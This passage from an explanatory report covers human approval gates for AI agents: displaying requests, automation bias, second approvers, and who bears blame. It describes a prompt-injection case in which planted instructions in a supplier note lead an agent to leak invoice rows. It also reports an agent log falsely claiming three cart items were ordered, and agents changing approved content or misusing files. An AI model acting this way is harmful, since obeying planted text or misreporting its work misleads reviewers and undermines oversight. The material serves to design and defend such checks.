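Because everyone answered at a single point in time, the survey can't show whether heavy approval or poor performance came first. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after failed releases, so some low performers may have had approval boards because their software kept failing. Very large companies also performed worse and tend to have heavier procedures, so size may explain part of the link. An extra approval can be expected to slow releases, so the missing reduction in failures is the more useful result, though a survey like this could easily miss a modest benefit. At one point the report describes heavy approval as negatively correlated with failure rates in earlier research, which would mean fewer failures, but this looks like a slip because the surrounding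 text contradicts it.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change during development, with automated tests for routine faults and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. A committee far from the work may not understand what a change will do, whereas a colleague often knows things that aren't in the request. A clear procedure also helps. Respondents who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

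Later research reached similar conclusions but didn't repeat the test. The *2020 State of DevOps Report*, from Puppet and CircleCI, two companies that sell automation software, associated the most effective change management with more automation and much less manual approval. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* found that teams with faster code reviews had 50 percent higher delivery performance, but cautioned that speeding up reviews won't help a team whose delays have other causes.

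The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) had nearly 5,000 responses, but none of the questions behind its analysis were about approval by an external body. The closest was about how often people's work depends on waiting for input, a review or a deliverable from someone else. DORA's guidance on change approval still relies on the 2019 result, from before AI agents wrote much of the code. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) summarises the newer research as finding that AI lets teams deliver more software, but often with less stability. Reviewers would then have more changes to examine, and more of them would be faulty.

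## What an approval request should show

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a harmful action if the request leaves out the fact that makes it harmful. That fact may come from several steps earlier in the pipeline.

### A harmless-looking request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. One document the agent reads is a supplier's note with planted instructions. The agent follows them and copies the individual invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

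Nothing in the request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. But several steps earlier, the agent put content in the file that violates an instruction. The request doesn't show that content, so even a reviewer who remembers the instruction can't tell that the agent has broken it.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a banned recipient, is visible in the request itself. Printing the recipient in large type would help a reviewer catch a banned recipient but not the problem with report.csv. The changed bank account in the payment pipeline was just as hard to spot from the request alone.

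A full log of the agent's steps would give the reviewer the missing fact, but the reviewer would have to find the two or three lines that matter and work out how they connect.

### Four principles

Hossain and colleagues designed a display that leaves the reviewer less of this work. It begins with the user's exact instruction, because someone who opens the request an hour later may remember only that the auditor was supposed to get something about invoices.

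The request should then show the exact action, including the tool, the file and the recipient. These details should come from a record of what the agent did, not from the agent's description, which can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes one person who ordered food through an agent. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart held only two.

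The third principle is to state the combined consequence of the agent's earlier work and the approval. Just above the buttons, the display shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The display doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the instruction.

The approval request should link each claim to the logged steps that support it and mark where evidence is missing. The evidence must concern the specific item the agent is about to act on. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of refunding a duplicate charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent needs evidence that this particular charge, not another for the same amount, is a duplicate, is eligible for a refund and has the right amount.

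A request for the suspicious payment might look like this under the four principles:

| Part of the request | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay approved invoices to the accounts we have on file." |
| Action | Transfer €8,400 to the account ending 4417 |
| Consequence | The money goes to an account the company has never paid |
| Evidence | Invoice; purchase order; last payment, to the account ending 2093. No record of a call to the supplier |

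In Hossain and colleagues' system, a monitoring program produces the consequence statement by tracking which files the agent used to make each new file. Because it treats each new file as possibly containing anything from its sources, it sometimes links a file to data that never went into it. In a separate test, the monitor missed about a tenth of violations, and a reviewer who trusts its summary could miss them too. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could cause automation bias, and they propose a further study to test whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong summaries.

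### Four displays compared

Hossain and colleagues tested the design on 80 volunteers recruited through social media, each of whom was given one of four displays. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on harmful requests and six on harmless ones, for 960 in total.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
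| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by the four principles | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With the short description, volunteers approved more than half of the harmful requests, even though half of all requests were harmful. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The benefit of rearranging that information is much less certain. The log and the rearranged version contain the same facts and differ only in arrangement. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the rearranged version.

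After adjusting for differences between volunteers and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the arrangement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Under their model, there is a 95 percent probability that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 points (the 95 percent credible interval), so the arrangement may have made no difference to safety. It seemed to save about five seconds per decision, though the interval for that estimate almost reaches zero.

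The arrangement did not help when the violation depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

Adding information between the first display and the last raised the catch rate from 45 to about 76 percent, but it also raised the false refusal rate from about 8 to 14 percent. If those rates held in a pipeline with 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, reviewers would stop about three more harmful actions and refuse about 58 more harmless ones. Each decision would also take about twice as long, so one person could answer roughly 110 requests an hour instead of 220. The added information is worth showing for large payments to new accounts, but probably not for €300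 payments to regular suppliers.

The rates probably wouldn't hold, because people miss more when harm is rare. The volunteers were also unpaid and had no stake in the outcome. Hossain and colleagues did not publish their planned analysis in advance, and they describe the results as exploratory. Only 20 people used each display, so a few careless volunteers could noticeably shift a percentage.

### Commands and their effects

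Programming agents often ask people to approve a command without showing what it will change. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved actions that were approved automatically and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, so six must have involved both.

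In one example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt shows a long line of code that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and then searches for both words. The code changes one word in one file, but the user has to work that out by reading it. The prompt also offers a standing rule allowing that type of editing command.

Short commands can be just as opaque, like the "clean" command described earlier. One prompt in the reports showed only a request to run a project's setup script, but approving it also approved whatever code the script contained.

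People rarely report a prompt that worked, so the 105 reports don't give a failure rate for user review. Of all 290 reports, 158 involve confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm. An AI agent did much of the labelling, which the researchers then reviewed.

Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the effects instead. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. At the end of a session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and can discard the changes. Caper, the automated check described earlier, gives a model a similar report. YoloFS still asks before the agent opens a sensitive file, because once the agent has read a password, nobody can undo that.

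In a test on 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so the agents left them in place for the user to review. The user can then reject them, but could miss them in a long list of changes.

A payment system can't do a trial run of a transfer this way, so it has to predict the effect from data it already has, such as whether the company has paid that account before.

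### Binding approval to the action

An approval must permit only the action the reviewer saw, because even a perfect display is useless if the system then does something else.

An approval gate should check that the content of an action, as well as its name, matches what the reviewer approved. Suppose a reviewer checks report.csv, finds only totals and approves sending it. If the agent then adds invoice rows, the file name and recipient still match the approval. The gate could prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the approved file, a short code calculated from its contents, and refusing to send the file if the code has changed.

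Saving a request is a simple way to keep its details from changing before it is carried out. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the system stores the complete request when it reaches the gate, then carries out the stored version after approval. The agent can work on other things while it waits.

A saved request can still become wrong when something else changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves the payment of an invoice and then blocks the supplier. The amount and account are the same, but the payment should no longer go out. Under the proposed design, a change to the target, the amount or the relevant circumstances cancels the approval. Each approval also works only once, because software that loses its connection and tries again might otherwise pay the same invoice twice.

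Cancelling an approval creates another request for the reviewer, so the designer has to choose which changes justify it. Blocking a supplier should cancel approval of a payment to them, but correcting a spelling mistake in their postal address probably shouldn't.

Existing software often lacks this protection. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports tests of several frameworks for running agents. Of the eight in which binding could be measured, three passed, one partly passed and four failed. With a framework that fails, a company's records could show a named person approving a payment they never saw.

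### Faster checking and false confidence

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found this in the last of three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants worked with the agent's ordinary log and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and only three noticed.

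The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the displays came with different tasks. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart probably encourages this, because it can show a sensible plan without showing that one of the steps went wrong.

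For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full log. The display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the evidence. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

When participants caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, which is only two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

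Reviewers were more confident when they missed errors with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. There were 11 missed errors per display, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. Any increase is worrying for an approval gate, because a confident reviewer is less likely to ask a colleague or phone the supplier before approving.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks misled people. A requirement got a tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if the claim was wrong. The study didn't test the display without ticks. Until someone does, it seems sensible to reserve ticks for facts that a separate program has verified.

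Reviewers may also run many checks but omit the one they need. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants ran tests and inspected results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than others. A payment screen could show which check is missing, such as a comparison of the new account with earlier payments.

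### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, describes how a trader at Citigroup in London approved an enormous mistaken order on 2 May 2022 despite hundreds of warnings. The trader had entered the order personally, and so was checking their own work rather than a colleague's or an agent's.

The trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for number of units instead of the one for value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

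To confirm the size, the trader looked at a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by their price. The price feed was unavailable that morning, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them. If the system had shown that the price was missing, the trader would not have seen a figure that falsely appeared to confirm the size.

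A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the regulator responsible for the soundness of banks, adds that 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which a trader could. The main limits were:

| What the limit applied to | Threshold | Could the trader override it? |
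|---|---:|---|
| Value of the order for one company's shares | $2 billion | No |
| Number of shares in one order | 200 million | No |
| Value of one order | $50 million | Yes |
| One order as a share of average daily trading | 30% | Yes |
| Total value of the basket | $100 million | Yes |

The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once, without scrolling through the list. The one warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom, and it gave no figure because of the missing price.

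One more window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was roughly 3,400 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK" even though the window stated the consequence correctly. The notices don't explain why the trader missed the error, but someone who has just seen the expected number and dismissed a long list of warnings may not read the next window carefully.

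Later controls suspended most of the orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order. The firm lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

Both regulators criticise the warning window, which mixed hard and soft blocks in one list and let traders dismiss it unread. But they say the main failure was the lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order, whether or not the trader read the warnings.

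Eleven days after the error, Citigroup added the limit on a basket's total value in London and reduced the hard limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. A $3 billion basket, about 50 times what the trader intended, could still pass the new total limit if no single order in it exceeded $250 million. For mistakes of that size, the firm still depends on the trader reading the warning, so the total value should be on the warning's first line.

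## Reducing automation bias during review

A good approval screen can show the fact that makes a request harmful, but the reviewer still has to use it. Organisations can change when reviewers see the software's recommendation, what they are accountable for, who else must sign off and how they train. Several of these measures make reviewers check more, but there is less evidence that they help reviewers catch more harmful actions.

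### Judging before seeing the recommendation

People are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. One remedy is to make the reviewer decide first. For example, payment software could ask the clerk to type the last four digits of the account number in the supplier's file before it shows the one on the invoice. A clerk who has just typed 2093 will probably notice that the account number on the invoice ends in 4417.

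A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. One forcing design made participants choose before they saw the suggestion, then let them revise their choice. Another showed the suggestion only when they pressed a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

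When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants answered as follows:

| Design | Followed the AI | Made a different mistake | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Forcing step | 48% | 26% | 27% |
| No AI | – | – | 49% |

The forcing steps helped, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. For the complete decision, which included choosing the substitute, agreement with wrong advice fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which could be due to chance. The three forcing steps also didn't differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a delay.

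Across all questions, participants picked the correct ingredient about equally often with and without forcing (57 and 56 percent). These averages imply that forcing made them about five points less accurate when the AI was right. That drop may be due to chance, but if these rates held at an approval gate where only 10 of 1,000 suggestions were wrong, forcing would correct about two of the wrong suggestions and introduce errors into about 50 correct ones.

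Buçinca and colleagues also report that people disliked the designs that helped them most. Their evidence is mainly a correlation between liking or trusting the AI more and doing worse when it was wrong. Participants' average rating for wanting to use the system was 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they found the forcing designs more complex. Reviewers who find a step tedious may look for a way around it, such as copying the four digits from the invoice.

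Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In Buçinca's experiment too, forcing clearly improved complete decisions only among people who do enjoy it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on a task closer to reviewing an agent's approval request. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to predict what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

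The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the "what if" group accepted the most. The assumptions group differed reliably only from the "what if" group, not from the group with no questions. But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgement were 55 percent lower with the assumptions questions than with none. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions questions, but these results don't establish that they work better than an ordinary screen. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so their opinions would have been a poor guide to which questions to use.

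Teaching people to make themselves stop and think is no more dependable. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes two studies of such training, neither involving AI. The training reduced mental health professionals' diagnostic errors in a randomised trial, but it didn't help medical students in the other study.

### Making reviewers answerable

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. In a flight simulation study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students accountable for different parts of the task. Students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, according to *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023).

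The effect on professionals is less clear. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in a simulator made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check carefully, so telling someone they are accountable won't necessarily have the same effect.

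Accountability may help more when the software is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

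A company could ask its clerk to explain a few randomly chosen approvals each week, including what the clerk compared and where the information came from. Five explanations at ten minutes each would take the clerk and a supervisor 50 minutes. Asking only about payments that went wrong would take less time, but at a gate where harm is rare, the clerk might go months without a question.

### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

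In a personnel-selection experiment, Kupfer and colleagues compared accountability with a warning about errors. The 93 participants, 90 percent of them full-time students, played human resources managers and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two unqualified people and underrated one qualified person. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the overview.

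One group of participants read basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. In each group, some participants saw one percentage score per applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

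| Average result | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility reminder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detailed pages people opened for the first job, an effect of 0.67 standard deviations. For the second job, it increased the time they spent on transcripts of the applicants' answers to a chatbot. The groups didn't differ reliably on most other measures of checking. The warning didn't improve people's choices, though those who read it were more satisfied with theirs.

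The task may have been too easy to reveal an improvement, since every group chose an average of more than four suitable applicants out of five. Participants who checked the pages that revealed the errors more often chose better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. Checking probably matters, but a warning may not make people check enough, or may lead them to check the wrong pages.

The reminder of responsibility made participants feel more responsible but had no reliable effect on what they checked or chose. Kupfer and colleagues point out that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them. They also cite research in which responsibility for the decision process improved performance but responsibility for the outcome didn't. That difference can't fully explain the result, because participants in this experiment were told they would be asked about their reasoning. Adding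 "You are responsible for this payment" to an approval screen is easy, but this experiment gives little reason to expect much from it.

Participants who saw a single score chose as well as those who saw more detail, and they looked at the other pages about as much. They spent less time on the overview, about 106 seconds compared with 181 for the first job. Kupfer and colleagues advise against single scores because they add little and could encourage people to oversimplify. The advice is reasonable, but the experiment didn't find any harm from single scores.

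The wording of a warning may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants in a medical task how often an AI was wrong. Emphasising its risk of error worked better than emphasising its accuracy. A payment screen could therefore warn that "1 in 20 matches is wrong" instead of stating that the matching is 95 percent accurate. The warning is easy to add to any screen, but a clerk who sees it fifty times a day will presumably stop reading it.

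### Explanations that people can check

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task unaided.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports experiments on how explanations affect people's reliance on wrong suggestions. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Each suggestion came with no explanation, a full one, or a partial one meant to make people work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. Presumably, a person can check a fully explained route by adding up the distances, which is harder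 when some are missing.

Most decisions are harder to check than a route. According to Buçinca and colleagues, people seldom weigh each explanation on its merits. Instead, they form a general impression of the system's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. Their experiment didn't test that effect, because every suggestion came with an explanation.

If the software warns that the company has never paid an account, the clerk can confirm it in seconds from the payment history. Building the link to that history is the difficult part. An organisation that can't provide a quick way to check an explanation may do better to leave the explanation out, since it takes time to read and could make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

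### Why a second approver adds less than expected

Suppose two clerks each catch 50 percent of harmful transfers. If their misses are independent, the second catches half of what the first misses, and together they catch 75 percent:

**1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75**

Two clerks' errors are independent if the second clerk is equally likely to miss a harmful transfer whether or not the first missed it. This is unlikely, even if the clerks never speak to each other, because some transfers are harder to judge than others. Suppose half of the harmful transfers are obvious, and each clerk catches 90 percent of them, while the other half are well disguised, and each clerk catches 10 percent. Each clerk then catches 50 percent overall. Together they catch 99 percent of the obvious transfers but only 19 percent of the disguised ones, or 59 percent overall.

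| How the clerks' misses are related | One clerk | Two clerks | Three clerks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Half of harmful transfers obvious, half disguised | 50% | 59% | 63.5% |
| All clerks miss the same transfers | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the mistakes of human testers and an automated check overlapped. The testers did even worse on the commands that the check had missed.

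Requiring a second signature can also make both reviewers less careful. If each reviewer catches 50 percent of errors when working alone but only 30 percent when expecting the other to check, two independent reviewers together catch 51 percent, barely more than one working alone. In Skitka's flying task, pairs of students were as prone to automation bias as students working alone.

A second approver doubles the cost of review and nearly doubles false refusals. If each clerk refuses 3 percent of harmless payments and their mistakes are independent, the two together refuse 5.9 percent. A company may still want two signatures because they prevent one dishonest clerk from making a payment alone.

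### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Instead, it sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. One person had entered the payment, a second had checked the entry and a third had given final approval.

A federal court in New York later found that, to pay the interest, the staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting the principal required entries in three fields of the software. The first person filled in only one, and all three people believed that was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't show how much. The staff expected the interest to leave, so the warning didn't surprise them.

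Citibank noticed the mistake the next day. Some lenders kept about $500 million, and the bank won its claim to that money only on appeal in 2022.

The three approvals gave little protection because the approvers shared a mistaken belief about the software. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. A better second check would have used different information, such as a comparison of the total about to leave the bank with the interest due.

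When a supplier has a new account number, the second clerk could phone the supplier on a number from the company's own records instead of reading the first clerk's screen. The second clerk should also decide before learning what the first decided. A phone call takes several minutes, so the company would have to reserve it for large payments and changed accounts.

### Rotation, breaks and practice without the software

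Reviewers also lose attention over hours and skill over months. Mitchell and colleagues propose many measures against both in a position paper, but they ran no trials. Other researchers have tested some of the proposals, including asking people to record their own view first, letting them choose when to see the AI's output, and interrupting them with questions. Two new ideas have not yet been tested: tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

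For longer-term problems, Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. They cite a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy that supports the second kind of rotation. Participants monitored an automated engine display while steering and managing fuel. Some did the engine task by hand for ten minutes midway through the experiment. When the automation resumed, they detected more of its failures than participants who had left it running throughout.

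A clerk could similarly match invoices by hand for one hour of a 40-hour week. This would take 2.5 percent of the clerk's time and preserve some of the knowledge that Bainbridge feared operators would lose. The 1996 result comes from live monitoring alongside other tasks, so the benefit at an approval gate could be smaller.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, and shifts that divide long-running tasks among several people, but they report no trial of either at an approval gate. Breaks are probably sensible, but they reduce the number of requests reviewers can handle. A clerk who can review 60 transfers an hour can review only 55 with a five-minute break each hour. If 50 transfers arrive an hour, the earlier formula gives an average time at the gate of about 12 minutes instead of six. Reviewers may hurry between breaks unless the organisation also adds staff or sends fewer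 requests.

Other proposals say that the reviewer should understand the work, shouldn't benefit from the action going ahead, and shouldn't have a target for the number of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of these either, but a clerk who gets a bonus for clearing the queue has an obvious reason to approve without reading.

### Seeded test cases with feedback

Seeded test cases can train reviewers as well as measure their catch rate. If a clerk approves a seeded invoice with a changed account, the software blocks the payment and immediately shows what the clerk missed. Clerks never hear about most of their real mistakes, so they can't learn from them in this way.

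Airports have long used threat image projection to test baggage screeners. The X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. The practice addresses two causes of missed weapons by making targets less rare and telling screeners when they are wrong.

Wolfe and colleagues tested a related method in 2007 with volunteers who searched simulated X-ray images of luggage. Short retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped the volunteers keep finding targets in later stretches where targets were rare and nobody gave feedback. The researchers attributed the effect of rarity mainly to people becoming less willing to answer "yes", not to a loss in their ability to tell targets from other objects. Such retraining would therefore probably increase false alarms as well as correct detections.

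Research on process control suggests that experiencing a failure reduces automation bias more than reading about one. Kupfer and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who encountered system errors during training relied less on the system afterwards. They suggest deliberately adding errors to decision software and pointing out the ones people overlook. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to a missed case with a break, a change of task or retraining.

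A company with 200 transfers a day, two of them harmful, could seed eight fake harmful ones among them as tests. This would raise the share of harmful requests from 1 to almost 5 percent and add about 4 percent more work. The tests would need to include rare kinds of harm, such as changed accounts, and look like ordinary requests, since a clerk who recognises them can catch them without checking the other requests.

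Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff. A clerk who fears a penalty for every missed case has a reason to refuse anything unusual. Keeping the training results out of performance reviews would reduce that incentive.

### Choosing measures for a gate

The costs differ enough that few gates would justify every measure:

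| Measure | Evidence | Cost | Gates it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the recommendation | Mixed: less reliance on wrong advice about meals, no benefit in psychiatric decisions | Extra time per request, possibly more false refusals | Few requests, each with a fact the reviewer can look up independently |
| Ask reviewers to explain their checks | Accountability helped students but had no significant effect on pilots | Supervisor's and reviewer's time | Regular staff with stable duties |
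| Warn about errors | More checking, no better choices of applicants | Almost none | Any gate, but not as the main safeguard |
| Explain the recommendation | Helps when checking the explanation is easier than solving the task | Building links to evidence, reading time | Requests with records that the reviewer can compare quickly |
| Add a second approver | Pairs did no better in a flying task; three approvers missed the Revlon error | Double the review time, longer waits, more false refusals | Large irreversible payments, with a different source for each check |
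| Practise without the software | Better detection of failures in a flight simulation | A few hours a month | Skilled work where software now does most cases |
| Enforce breaks and shifts | No trial at an approval gate | Lost capacity or more staff | Continuous queues |
| Seed test cases and give feedback | Retraining improved detection of rare targets in simulated luggage | A few percent more requests, false refusals, staff trust | Busy gates where harm is rare |

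## Who is responsible for an approved decision

When a clerk approves a fraudulent transfer, the company's log shows the clerk's name beside it. Some people think the purpose of an approval gate is to make a person answerable, because software can't be. Others think the clerk takes the blame for a failure that other people built into the pipeline.

### The case for a named approver

*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), an article on the EU's AI Act, sets out the first view. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't be held liable, whereas a human can compensate victims and be deterred from causing harm. If a doctor has to confirm every diagnosis an AI system suggests, the doctor is accountable for the wrong ones.

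A named approver also gives the person affected someone to ask. A family that loses its housing benefit can ask the caseworker why. If nobody made the decision, the office may pass the family from one department to another.

Being answerable for a decision can mean explaining it, paying for the harm or being punished for it. The argument for a named approver is strongest for explaining, because the approver knows what they looked at. It is weak for paying. None of the three people who approved Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders could have repaid $900 million, but the bank could absorb the loss. A victim can also sue a company, as a legal person, without knowing who approved the decision. Punishment deters people only from what they could have avoided. Experiments on whether accountability makes reviewers more careful have had mixed results.

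Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on the system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. They still think human oversight is better than none, at least from a regulator's point of view.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

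One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a key tank, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began, but newspapers blamed human error.

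In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that aircraft. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automation rather than flying by hand.

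Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The public blamed the machine. Elish points out that the technician could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the problem to the manufacturer. Operators are more exposed to blame when news breaks immediately and they could see that something was wrong. A reviewer at an approval gate is exposed in both ways, because the approval is recorded with a time and a name and is probably the first thing an investigator finds.

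Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't establish how often the pattern occurs. The article is about public blame and leaves legal liability aside. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 made serious mistakes. The concept doesn't excuse a reviewer who had everything they needed to review a decision but didn't look at it.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

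Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that laws can create the same problem. Green surveyed 41 policies, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that a person be free to override the software, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

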